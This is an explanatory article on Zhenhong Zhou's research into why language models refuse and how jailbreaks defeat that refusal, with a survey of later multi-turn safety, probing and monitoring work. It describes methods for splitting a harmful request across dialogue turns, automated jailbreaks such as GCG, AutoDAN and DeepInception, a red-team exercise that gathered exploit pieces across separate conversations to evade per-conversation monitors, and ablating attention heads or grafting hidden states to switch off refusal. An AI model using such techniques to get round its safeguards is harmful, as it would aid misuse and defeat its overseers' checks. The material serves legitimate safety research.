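# Zhenhong Zhou's research on safety attention heads and hidden states in language models

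## Zhou's papers, the terms they use, and refusal over several turns

Zhenhong Zhou is a computer scientist who studies how large language models refuse harmful requests and why they sometimes fail to. Zhou earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) and spent most of 2024 as an intern at Tongyi, Alibaba's AI laboratory. In August 2025, Zhou began a doctorate at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

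Three papers from 2024 form the core of this work. *Speak Out of Turn* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from February, tested how commercial chatbots behave when harm builds up over a conversation. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* followed in June and looked for signs of refusal in the numbers a model computes between reading a request and answering it. It was published in the Findings volume of EMNLP 2024, a conference on language processing. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced part of a model's refusals to a few very small components. It appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and was an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

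### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. The last token of a request matters most in Zhou's work, because the model computes the first word of its reply from that token's final hidden state.

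Tokens exchange information only through attention heads. Each layer of Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 of them, working in parallel. A head contains three matrices of learned numbers, Q, K and V, and multiplies each token's hidden state x by all three:

query q = Qx, key k = Kx, value v = Vx

The query works roughly like a search term and the key like a label on each token. To update token i, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token j up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1:

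aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key, and the sum over m covers the same tokens as j. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The layer multiplies this output by one more matrix and adds the result to the token's hidden state. So the query and key matrices determine how much weight a head gives each token, and the value matrix determines what it copies from those tokens. A researcher can disable either part without changing the other. Disabling part of a model to see how its behaviour changes is called ablation.

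A base model has only been pre-trained on text. An aligned model is a base model trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, usually with example answers first and then with rewards based on human preferences. This further training changes whether the model provides the harmful knowledge it gained in pre-training, but leaves most of that knowledge in place. A jailbreak is therefore possible, meaning an input written to make an aligned model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

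Researchers measure jailbreaks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. The ASR therefore always depends on the judge as well as the model. The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I cannot", and any reply without one of them counts as a success, even if it is evasive or useless. Another language model can instead judge the content of the reply, but models have different thresholds for what is harmful, and two of them can give very different judgments of the same text.

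### *Speak Out of Turn*

The February 2024 paper studies models only through their inputs and outputs. It finds that a conversation can add up to harmful help even though each turn, read alone, looks acceptable or at worst borderline. A model that evaluates each message separately may never receive one that seems harmful enough to refuse. According to Zhou and colleagues, though, alignment works on most turns, and the failure appears in the last reply, which combines material from the earlier ones.

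Zhou and colleagues started from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests that jailbreak researchers already used widely. They turned the requests into two sets of short dialogues. The set written by hand averaged 2.43 questions per request, with a maximum of four, and the set written by GPT-4 averaged two. They tested both sets on the versions of five commercial models available in early 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1 and Claude-2, and Google's Gemini-Pro. The developers have since replaced all five several times, so the rates describe only those older versions.

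Since no single reply has to be harmful, the judges assessed whole dialogues. GPT-4 gave each one a yes-or-no verdict and a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned for the purpose, labelled each one safe or unsafe. The authors also ran two controls with GPT-4 as judge. In one they put all the questions of a dialogue into a single message, and in the other they made the original AdvBench request.

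| Model | Dialogue, judged by GPT-4 | Dialogue, judged by Llama Guard | Same questions in one turn, judged by GPT-4 | Direct request, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.06% | 13.56% | 17.53% | 0.38% |
| GPT-4 | 38.95% | 8.54% | 9.61% | 0.00% |
| Claude-1 | 49.17% | 12.61% | 12.87% | 0.00% |
| Claude-2 | 22.77% | 13.69% | 5.79% | 0.00% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.00% | 19.72% | 21.65% | 0.57% |

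The dialogue columns are for the hand-written set. The results for direct requests show that the models had learned to refuse this material, since the two rates above zero amount to only two and three requests out of 520. Any success the dialogues had therefore came despite this learned refusal.

Putting the questions into one message raised the rates to between 6% and 22%. This increase came from the wording of the questions alone. Spreading the same questions over several turns raised the rate three to four times for every model. The paper does not specify whether the one-message control used the hand-written questions or GPT-4's, but the dialogues score higher than the control with either set. Adding an older jailbreak technique to the last turn of the hand-written dialogues raised the rates by only another two to four percentage points.

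So the conversation itself does seem to have an effect, but its size is harder to determine because the control changes more than the number of turns. A model given several questions in one message will probably write less about each, which leaves the judge less text in which to find harm. Some of the drop could therefore come from shorter answers rather than more refusals. The paper reports only GPT-4's verdicts for the one-message control, so the comparison can't be checked against a second judge.

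A second judge would have been useful, because GPT-4 and Llama Guard disagreed widely on the dialogues themselves. For four of the five models, replacing GPT-4 with Llama Guard lowered the rate by more than putting all the questions into one message did. The judges differed in more than their thresholds, since GPT-4 rated Claude-2 the safest of the five on the hand-written set and Llama Guard rated it the second worst. GPT-4 also rated Claude-2's dialogues far more harmful with the automatic questions than with the hand-written ones (62.31% against 22.77%), while Llama Guard rated them less harmful (8.50% against 13.69%). OpenAI's Moderation API, a content filter used as a further check, flagged none of the hand-written dialogues with GPT-4 or Claude-2 and 14.3% of those with Gemini-Pro. All three agreed on little except that Gemini-Pro did worst on the hand-written set.

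Zhou and colleagues trust GPT-4's judgments over the classifier's. After checking some cases by hand, they argue that GPT-4 understands context better and so detects harm hidden across turns. This is plausible, since a small classifier could easily miss such harm, just as the models under study do. But they don't report how many cases they read or how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers, and they chose model judges partly to spare people from reading harmful text. They also asked GPT-4 only whether a text is potentially harmful to readers or society, not whether the model gave the help that the original request sought. A dialogue that discusses a dangerous subject in a cautionary tone could therefore count as harmful. The 81% for Gemini-Pro is the share of conversations that GPT-4 judged harmful in this broad sense, which is a looser measure than a strict ASR. The share that would have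 helped someone do harm may be much lower.

The paper also reports that dialogues with more turns were more often harmful, had higher harmfulness scores and ended in longer final replies, and it suggests that still longer conversations would increase the harm. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers sorted existing dialogues by length instead of testing the same request at two, three and four turns. The length depended on how many questions a person had thought each request needed. Requests that need four questions may well differ in subject or complexity from requests that need two, and those differences could produce more harm even if the extra turns had no effect. Longer dialogues also give the judge more text to object to. A proper test would hold the request fixed and vary the length, as *CompanionSafe* did two years later.

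Zhou and colleagues draw on earlier work by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, who attributed jailbreaks to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to help and to avoid harm, and an attacker can use the first aim to undermine the second. In a conversation, the tendency to help includes the habit of following instructions from turn to turn. The second cause is mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle. Zhou and colleagues point out that safety fine-tuning typically uses single exchanges, and that the conversations used in preference training and adversarial testing mostly stay on one topic. Dialogues like the ones they built were rare in both sets of data.

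The account fits the results, but the study did not test it, which would have required giving a model safety training on such dialogues and checking whether the gap closed. The authors propose such training as a remedy, along with better understanding of context, so that a model can connect questions that look unrelated. They expect this to be difficult because a skilled user can make the questions nearly independent of one another, and because developers also want models to follow instructions when the subject changes.

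### Multi-turn safety in 2025 and 2026

Almost three years later, the weakness has become small in some well-protected products but is still obvious in models without that protection. The newer measurements address several doubts about the 2024 study, though none is a replication of it.

*SafeMT* (2025) tested 17 models that take images as well as text, using dialogues of varying length built from harmful queries, and found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns rose. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested open models under sustained pressure from a user. The models gave safe responses 85–100% of the time at the first turn, much as on ordinary single-turn tests, but this did not reliably predict their later behaviour. The pattern held across 50 random seeds for the long conversations. However, the study used only two harmful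 objectives, one about specialised medical advice and one about weapons, so the results are little guide to how common the problem is across subjects.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for AI companions, has the design that comes closest to settling the question. One model plays the user and another plays the companion, without seeing the harmful aim or the grading criteria. The researchers generate all 1,300 test dialogues afresh at one, three, five and seven turns. Every length uses the same cases, so a difference between lengths cannot come from harder cases ending up in the longer group, which is the problem with the 2024 analysis.

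The most detailed figures for the large commercial models come from the developers' own safety reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. It describes tests in which a simulated user tries to steer a conversation gradually towards harm. Policy experts specify the user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model writes the user's messages. A conversation passes only if the model being tested behaves appropriately throughout.

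Child safety is the area where the card allows a direct comparison between single requests and conversations. Through the programming interface (API), with no system prompt, the model handled 99.90% of single harmful requests safely and 84% of the conversations appropriately, give or take six points. A longer conversation offers more chances to fail, which explains some of the gap, but if the model failed independently at each turn at its single-request rate, the pass rate would take about 170 turns to fall to 84%. The conversations must be harder in some other way, either because the simulated user asks more skilfully than the single requests do or because the accumulated context worsens the model's judgement. The two tests also use different grading, so the existence of the gap is more certain than its size. Four slightly older Claude models scored between 86% and 89% on the same conversations,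 which is within the margin of error.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the same model passed 100% of those conversations. The difference is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes guidance on safety. In February 2024, Zhou and colleagues had similarly noticed that the online version of Claude seemed better than the API at stopping some of their dialogues. Developers who build on the API alone have to add that protection themselves, as Anthropic recommends.

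Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts, and they describe problems close to the 2024 diagnosis. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic says that keeping safety judgements consistent over a long conversation still needs work. Its model performed about as well as the previous one in multi-turn tests overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism when it ran without a system prompt.

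OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports clearer progress. OpenAI used automated attackers that adjust their approach to the model's answers over several turns. It scored the model by the worst case, so the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors, and the attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognise familiar attacks. OpenAI also reports significant gains in separate tests on self-harm and violence, which use conversations where typically no single message reveals a harmful intent. These tests are the closest to the situation in *Speak Out of Turn*, although they are as much about noticing a user in danger as about stopping an attacker.

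Outside the companies, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tested models that handle images and text on conversations where the user's intent becomes unsafe only after several turns. In its worked examples, only Claude Opus 4.5 consistently refused and gave a clear reason once the intent was clear. The examples are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that this ability still varied a lot between developers in January 2026.

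One defence against multi-turn attacks leaves the chatbot unchanged and adds a second model to monitor the conversation. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, trained such a moderator on human-annotated dialogues to detect intent hidden across turns and alert the chatbot. The moderator in *SafeMT* works similarly and lowered the multi-turn ASR of several open models more than existing guard models did.

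This kind of monitor can only connect requests that it has access to. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, which blocked requests that stated the objective. But in ten sessions, the testers collected material piece by piece through requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Six of those sessions led to no working exploit. The other four did, but each time the testers needed a second, less capable model to supply the critical steps, and Anthropic expects such weaker models to achieve comparable results unaided. Some of the pieces came from separate conversations, so a check on a single conversation could not have connected them. OpenAI has begun to address this with a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations.

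The other approach changes the chatbot's own training, which is closer to what Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) starts from the observation that harmful requests spread over a conversation still succeed "far too often". It trains a model to assess the user's intent and commit to an explicit safety decision before writing its reply. A simple rule sets the training reward by comparing the decision with the known nature of the conversation. Across two model families and fourteen benchmarks, this method gave the best multi-turn safety of those compared but modestly reduced helpfulness. The researchers then intervened on the decision inside the model and found that it causally controls the reply. *Speak Out of Turn* could not provide such evidence because all five of its models were closed to outside inspection. Zhou's next paper used models whose hidden states anyone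 can read.

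## What hidden states show about refusal and jailbreaks

Before a chat model writes the first word of its reply, each layer updates the hidden state of the last token. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, proposed that refusal forms in three stages across these layers. In the first few layers, harmful and normal requests produce different hidden states, which the researchers attribute to ethical concepts learned in pre-training. In the middle layers, roughly 16 to 24 of the 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat, the model links this difference to tokens of assent or refusal, such as "sure" or "sorry". The late layers turn those tokens into the opening words of the reply. On this account, alignment training creates the link in the middle layers, and a jailbreak disrupts that link without removing the early difference between harmful and normal requests.

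If this is right, a jailbroken model still detects harmful requests, and developers should focus on strengthening the link between detection and refusal.

### The early layers

To find out what the early hidden states contain, Zhou and colleagues trained weak classifiers, also called probes, on them. They chose simple classifiers because if one can separate two kinds of request from the hidden states alone, the model must already have largely separated them. They used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary between two groups of points, and a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons. They drew samples of 500 prompts from three benchmarks of harmful requests and from a set of normal ones, trained classifiers for every layer, and kept 30% of the data for testing.

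At the embedding, before the first layer, accuracy was close to chance. It approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% within a few more. The pattern held in five model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and accuracy was about as high for base models as for aligned ones.

The score at the embedding is low because the last token has received nothing from the rest of the request at that point, and in chat format every prompt ends with the same token. The low score therefore doesn't show that the classifiers are unable to overfit (memorise their examples instead of finding a general pattern), as Zhou and his colleagues argue it does. A separate control tests for overfitting better. They shuffled the normal prompts, gave half of them one arbitrary label and half the other, and found accuracy near 50% in most models. Llama 3 and the Mistral models scored about 66% in chat format, which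 the researchers tentatively attribute to a different type of attention. But those scores are consistent with a test set of 450 prompts, and the others with a test set of 150, so the cause may be an uneven split of labels in a larger dataset. Either way, the control shows only that the method doesn't produce high accuracy when there is no pattern to find.

It is harder to establish what the classifiers detect when the labels are real, because the normal and harmful prompts came from different sources. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal prompts, 250 each, while the harmful ones came from the benchmarks. The two groups could therefore also differ in wording, length and subject. The paper's appendix shows that the classifiers can separate prompts by differences other than harmfulness. When the authors trained the same classifiers to tell GPT-4's normal prompts from Claude's, accuracy averaged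 about 95% across layers, although the topics were very similar and the authors found the two sets hard to tell apart by reading. Claude's prompts were longer, at 13.9 tokens on average against 9.8, but the authors couldn't confirm that length was the reason.

Harmless prompts written by GPT-4 don't differ ethically from those written by Claude. If a classifier can separate the two sets with 95% accuracy, it could also separate harmful from normal prompts about as accurately without relying on an ethical concept.

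The same objection weakens the claim about pre-training, since a base model also learns to represent style and subject. In an exploratory post on the open model Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace found that harmful and harmless prompts separate well near the start of training, when the model can distinguish them by little besides vocabulary. Zhou's plots do suggest that alignment changes the hidden states. When Zhou's team compressed these states into two dimensions, harmful and normal prompts formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers in most aligned models, but not in base models. Zhou's later work on attention heads offers different evidence that pre-training matters for safety.

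### Whether probes work on new data

Such high accuracy is easy to reproduce. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, reached up to 99% with small probes on intermediate hidden states. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, consistently exceeded 98%, then tested their probes on harmful prompts from benchmarks not used in training. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that had scored 99.5% flagged only 42% of the prompts in AdvBench and 29% of those in HarmBench. Across seven models, probes flagged between 0% and 43% of such prompts. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all failed this way, as did probes on base models.

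Further tests indicate that the probes had instead learned to recognise wording and sentence structure. A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored 84–100% on familiar data, usually above 95%. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, and the probes still labelled 63–92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless prompts, accuracy rose again to 83–100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program.

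These results undermine the probes more than the idea that the model represents harm. In the training data, harmful content and a particular style of request always occurred together, so training did not require a probe to separate them. The very low scores came only from AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts. On Dolly, an unfamiliar set of harmless prompts, the probes were still right 79–95% of the time. A probe that labels most unfamiliar prompts as harmless would produce this pattern. It could do so because it can no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, or only because its cut-off is in the wrong place for the new data. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset, so information about harm was evidently available somewhere in the computation.

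In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) avoided the cut-off problem by using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including attacks on AI agents as well as harmful requests, and repeatedly trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 under ordinary testing to 0.912, so the probe kept most of its ability to rank prompts. The wider range of training data probably helps explain why this result is so much better than Wang's.

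Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89% of the time using the raw hidden states and 96.6% of the time using features extracted from them. This is the same problem as in the GPT-4 and Claude control, on a much larger scale. Standard techniques for removing such shortcuts didn't close the gap.

A probe's result also depends on what the model is doing when its hidden state is read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised AUC by up to about four points in Llama and Gemma models, and by much less in Qwen, which already scored near the maximum. Irrelevant text of similar length didn't improve AUC for Llama. But asking for the meaningless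 labels A and B raised AUC as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", and David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

For Zhou's account, the layer a probe reads matters as much as the probe's accuracy. In Fomin's two papers, the probes that partly generalise read late layers. Wang's first-layer probes scored 94–98% on familiar data but flagged only 23–33% of AdvBench. So there is fair evidence that aligned models represent something related to harm that carries over between datasets, but little evidence that they do so within the first few layers.

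### The middle layers

For the second stage, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there.

In Llama-2-7b-chat, the first layers gave meaningless tokens. From about layer 16, tokens of agreement appeared for normal requests and tokens of refusal for harmful ones, and these developed into the opening of the reply. The authors call these positive and negative "emotions", meaning only whether the reply is heading towards agreement or refusal. In base models, the middle layers instead gave tokens related to format, such as "answer", for both kinds of request.

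This comparison is better evidence about alignment than the classifiers provide, because it shows a difference between base and aligned models where the classifiers showed almost none. It is less clear that the tokens belong to a separate stage, since a hidden state two-thirds of the way through the model's layers may just hold an unfinished version of the response's first word. The lens also relies on a conversion fitted to the last layer, so it can miss information that earlier layers store in another form.

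To measure how uniform the middle layers are, the authors defined Top-K Intermediate Consistency. For each of N prompts, take the k highest-scoring tokens at a given layer. Let f(t) be the number of prompts whose list includes token t, and let T be the k tokens with the highest counts. Then

C = (1/k) Σ f(t)/N, summed over the tokens t in T

For example, if there are four prompts and k is 2, "sorry" might be on all four lists and "cannot" on three, with "unfortunately" in its place on the fourth. The two highest counts are 4 and 3, so C = ½ × (4/4 + 3/4) = 0.875. If all four lists were identical, C would be 1. C does not depend on what the tokens mean, so a model that began every reply to a harmful request with "sure" would score as high as one that always began with "sorry".

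The authors calculated C with k = 5 for harmful requests, averaged it over eight middle layers, and compared it with each model's ASR. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Its instructions were to give a 10 to any reply that started to answer, even if it broke off, so this ASR measures whether a model begins to comply rather than how useful its answer is. Higher consistency was associated with lower ASR, with correlations of −0.516 for plain harmful requests and −0.810 for jailbreaks.

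These correlations come from only seven models, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide. The first runs from about −0.91 to +0.39, which includes zero, and the second from −0.97 to −0.15. One row of the published table appears misaligned, and correcting it gives correlations of about −0.46 and −0.80. The models also aren't independent, since both Vicuna models started from Llama 2 and one Mistral model is a further-trained version of the other.

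The stronger correlation mostly reflects a gap between two groups. Meta's three chat models had consistency above 0.54 and a jailbreak success rate below 5%, while the four Vicuna and Mistral models had consistency below 0.48 and a success rate above 48%. Among those four, the more consistent models weren't safer. Meta's models may have had more thorough safety training, which could produce both uniform refusals and resistance to jailbreaks without one causing the other.

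### Logit Grafting

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the middle layers control the reply, rather than merely correlate with it, by intervening on them with a method they call Logit Grafting. They ran five random normal prompts through a model and averaged the hidden states of each prompt's last token at one middle layer (the 23rd of 32, or the 28th of 40). Then they ran a harmful request and replaced its last token's hidden state at that layer with this average, but only while the model computed the first token of its reply.

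| Model | Plain harmful request | Plain request, grafted | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.00% | 1.72% | 4.66% | 20.75% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.00% | 1.53% | 1.01% | 10.86% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.18% | 23.61% | 0.72% | 34.25% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.1 | 38.72% | 81.50% | 72.96% | 81.86% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.2 | 7.25% | 39.69% | 68.22% | 76.41% |
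| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 11.39% | 78.77% | 65.32% | 90.65% |
| Vicuna-13b-v1.5 | 4.55% | 72.94% | 48.17% | 84.94% |

The attack success rate rose in every model, and in five of the seven, a plain request with grafting succeeded more often than a jailbreak. One vector at one position therefore has a large causal effect on refusal in most of these models. The model could still answer the harmful request rather than one of the five innocent prompts because the graft left all the earlier tokens in place and available to later layers.

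The two Llama-2 models hardly changed, and at least 98% of plain requests still failed. Perhaps their later layers recovered the signal from the earlier tokens, or perhaps the models began to agree and then refused once the intervention ended. Either way, their refusal doesn't depend on that single hidden state.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work by disturbing the same step, the link between an early judgement of harm and refusal. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it replaces the whole hidden state. This removes whatever the early layers had passed on about harm at that position, along with the supposed link to refusal. The replacement state comes from prompts that the model was about to answer, so it is not very surprising that it leads to an answer. The effect may be close to forcing the reply to begin with "sure", which would work without disturbing an earlier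 judgement.

Two other grafts would test jailbreaks more directly. A researcher could move the hidden state from a successful jailbreak into a plain harmful request and see whether the model complies, or move one from a refused request into the jailbreak and see whether the model refuses again. The paper reports one layer for each model size, so grafting at early and late layers would also help show whether the middle ones are special.

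### Harm and refusal as separate signals

The claim that jailbreaks leave the early judgement intact is also based on classifiers. Zhou and colleagues built jailbreaks with three methods: GCG, which appends a string of characters found by automated search; AutoDAN, which searches for text that reads more naturally; and DeepInception, which places the request inside layers of fiction. They trained classifiers to tell whether a hidden state came from a jailbreak, a plain harmful request or a normal one. By the sixth layer, the classifiers were at least 97% accurate in every model, while guessing would be right a third of the time.

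A classifier with a separate category for jailbreaks can identify them just by detecting unusual features, such as a strange suffix or a fictional frame. Its success doesn't show whether the model represents jailbreaks as harmful. Testing that requires defining harmful and harmless without using jailbreaks, then checking where jailbreaks fall relative to those categories.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at two positions: the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the request. Zhou's classifiers used the second position when prompts were in chat format. The researchers first located the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted, then compared them with those of harmful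 requests that it accepted. The accepted harmful requests lay closer to the refused harmful ones at the end of the user's request, but closer to the accepted harmless ones at the end of the whole prompt. The hidden state at the first position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the one at the second position whether the model will refuse it.

This makes Zhou's probe results for aligned models harder to interpret. Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, refused every plain harmful request, so harm and refusal always occurred together in the data, and a classifier at the end of the prompt could have used either.

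Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that their clusters might simply reflect the model misjudging the requests it handled wrongly, so they tested this with an intervention. They calculated a harmfulness direction from the clusters at the first position and a refusal direction from those at the second. In Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request could make the model refuse it. The researchers then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also reported that, for a harmful request, the refusal direction could turn a correct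 "Certainly" into "No", which is the wrong judgement but sounds like a refusal. These results are strong evidence for two distinct signals, and for the general idea in Zhou's account that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps.

The evidence from jailbreaks only partly supports Zhou's account. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally reduced the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three types of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal in place, as Zhou's account predicts. Disguising the request as code suppressed both. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal but activated the refusal direction, even though these jailbreaks succeeded. This result is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which the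 refusal signal decides the outcome. The harm signal returned while the model wrote its harmful answers, though more weakly for the attacks disguised as code.

The newer studies don't confirm the order of the layers either. In Zhou's account, harm appears first and refusal follows in the middle layers. Chua and colleagues found the harm and refusal directions most alike around layer 12 of 32 and most distinct between layers 20 and 28. In Zhao's results, the change from harm to refusal happens between two tokens, and removing the chat-format markers after a request made models refuse much less. These markers seem to help form the refusal, which an analysis of the last token alone would miss.

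Zhou and colleagues suggested training the link between harm and refusal directly. Chua and colleagues tried something close to this, in late layers rather than middle ones. They train a model so that harmful requests activate the harm and refusal directions together, and they do the same for the text of the reply, to catch attacks that hide the harm at first. This reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The models also received ordinary training in writing refusals, so the reduction doesn't measure the effect of the link alone.

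## How safety attention heads are found

Since tokens exchange information only through attention heads, some heads must carry the information that leads a model to refuse. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou and colleagues tried to find these heads by disabling heads and measuring how the model's response to harmful requests changed. They call a head a safety head if disabling it makes an aligned model refuse far fewer of those requests.

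### Two ways to disable a head

Researchers usually ablate a head by setting its output to zero. Zhou and colleagues instead multiply one of the head's matrices by a tiny number ε, such as 0.00001, and the effect depends on which matrix they choose.

Shrinking a head's query matrix shrinks every comparison between a query and a key by the same factor. The exponential of a number close to zero is close to 1, so the head gives nearly equal weight to every token it can attend to. Shrinking the key matrix has the same effect, because each comparison is a product of query and key. The authors call this undifferentiated attention. Shrinking the value matrix instead leaves the attention pattern intact but reduces the head's output to almost nothing. They call this scaling contribution, and it is practically the same as the usual method of setting the head's output to zero.

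Suppose a head gives four tokens the weights 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05. Its output is then mostly a copy of the second token's value:

Original: 0.05v₁ + 0.85v₂ + 0.05v₃ + 0.05v₄

Undifferentiated attention: 0.25v₁ + 0.25v₂ + 0.25v₃ + 0.25v₄

Scaling contribution: ε × (0.05v₁ + 0.85v₂ + 0.05v₃ + 0.05v₄) ≈ 0

The first method makes the attention weights nearly equal only if ε is very small. The largest weight here is 17 times each of the others, and multiplying the comparisons by ε raises that ratio to the power ε. With ε = 0.5 the ratio is still about 4, and the weights are 0.14, 0.58, 0.14 and 0.14, so the second token still gets the most weight. With ε = 0.001 all four weights round to 0.25.

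A head with undifferentiated attention therefore still adds to the hidden state, but what it adds is an average over all the tokens it can attend to. In Llama-2-7b-chat, this ablation weakens refusal much more than scaling contribution does, so the results below are for undifferentiated attention.

### Scoring a head on one request

The Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, measures how much ablating a head changes the model's prediction of the next token after a harmful request. Let p(t) be the probability that the original model gives to token t, and pₕ(t) the probability after ablating head h. Ships is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

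Ships(q, h) = Σₜ p(t) × ln(p(t) / pₕ(t))

For each token, the logarithm compares the probability before ablation with the probability after it. The sum averages these comparisons, weighting each by the token's original probability. The score is zero if ablation changes nothing, and large if the ablated model gives a low probability to tokens that were likely in the original model.

For example, suppose the original model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% and "Sure" 10%, and ablating a head makes them equally likely. The score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The score would be the same if the second token were "Unfortunately", even though the model would still be refusing. KL divergence measures any change in the distribution, whether or not it makes the model more likely to comply.

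The authors treat a high score as a loss of refusal. An aligned model answers different harmful requests with very similar refusals, so it starts with nearly all its probability on a few refusal tokens. Large models also contain many redundant parameters, and ablating a single head usually has little effect. The authors therefore argue that if ablating one head changes the distribution a lot, the probability has most likely moved towards compliance.

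Choosing candidate heads by their Ships scores is sensible, but a head can score high without supporting refusal. Ablating it could damage the model so that it writes nonsense, which would also give a high score. Ships also doesn't compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so a head that matters for any kind of text might look like a safety head. The model's output after ablation shows whether a high-scoring head supports refusal.

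Later papers use scores that account for the direction of a change. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which Zhou co-wrote, describes Ships as the fall in the probability of a refusal, with any rise counted as zero. That would deal with the "Unfortunately" problem, but the original paper uses a different formula. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) instead ranks heads using the refusal direction.

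### Ablating the top head for each request

Zhou and colleagues first calculated Ships separately for each request, ablated the head with the highest score, and let the model write up to 128 tokens. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct. The average attack success rate rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7b-v1.5.

For most of the requests Llama-2-7b-chat had been refusing, ablating a single head was enough to stop the refusal, at least by the paper's measure. That head could differ from one request to the next, so these figures don't show the effect of ablating one particular head across all requests.

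The prompt format also affects the figures. The main experiments used either the bare request or a plain template with the labels "Query" and "Answer", without a system prompt or the markers that Llama-2-7b-chat had seen in alignment training. The authors wanted to give every model the same input and to isolate the safety stored in a model's parameters from the safety that instructions add. When given a long safety prompt with a few example exchanges, even two base models with no safety training answered at most 5% of harmful requests.

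With Meta's official template and its short default system prompt, Llama-2-7b-chat answered none of the harmful requests in the three datasets. After ablation, the ASR rose above 30%. This setup is closer to how people use the model, and the effect is still large, though probably only about half the headline figure. The result also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the markers after a request help produce refusal.

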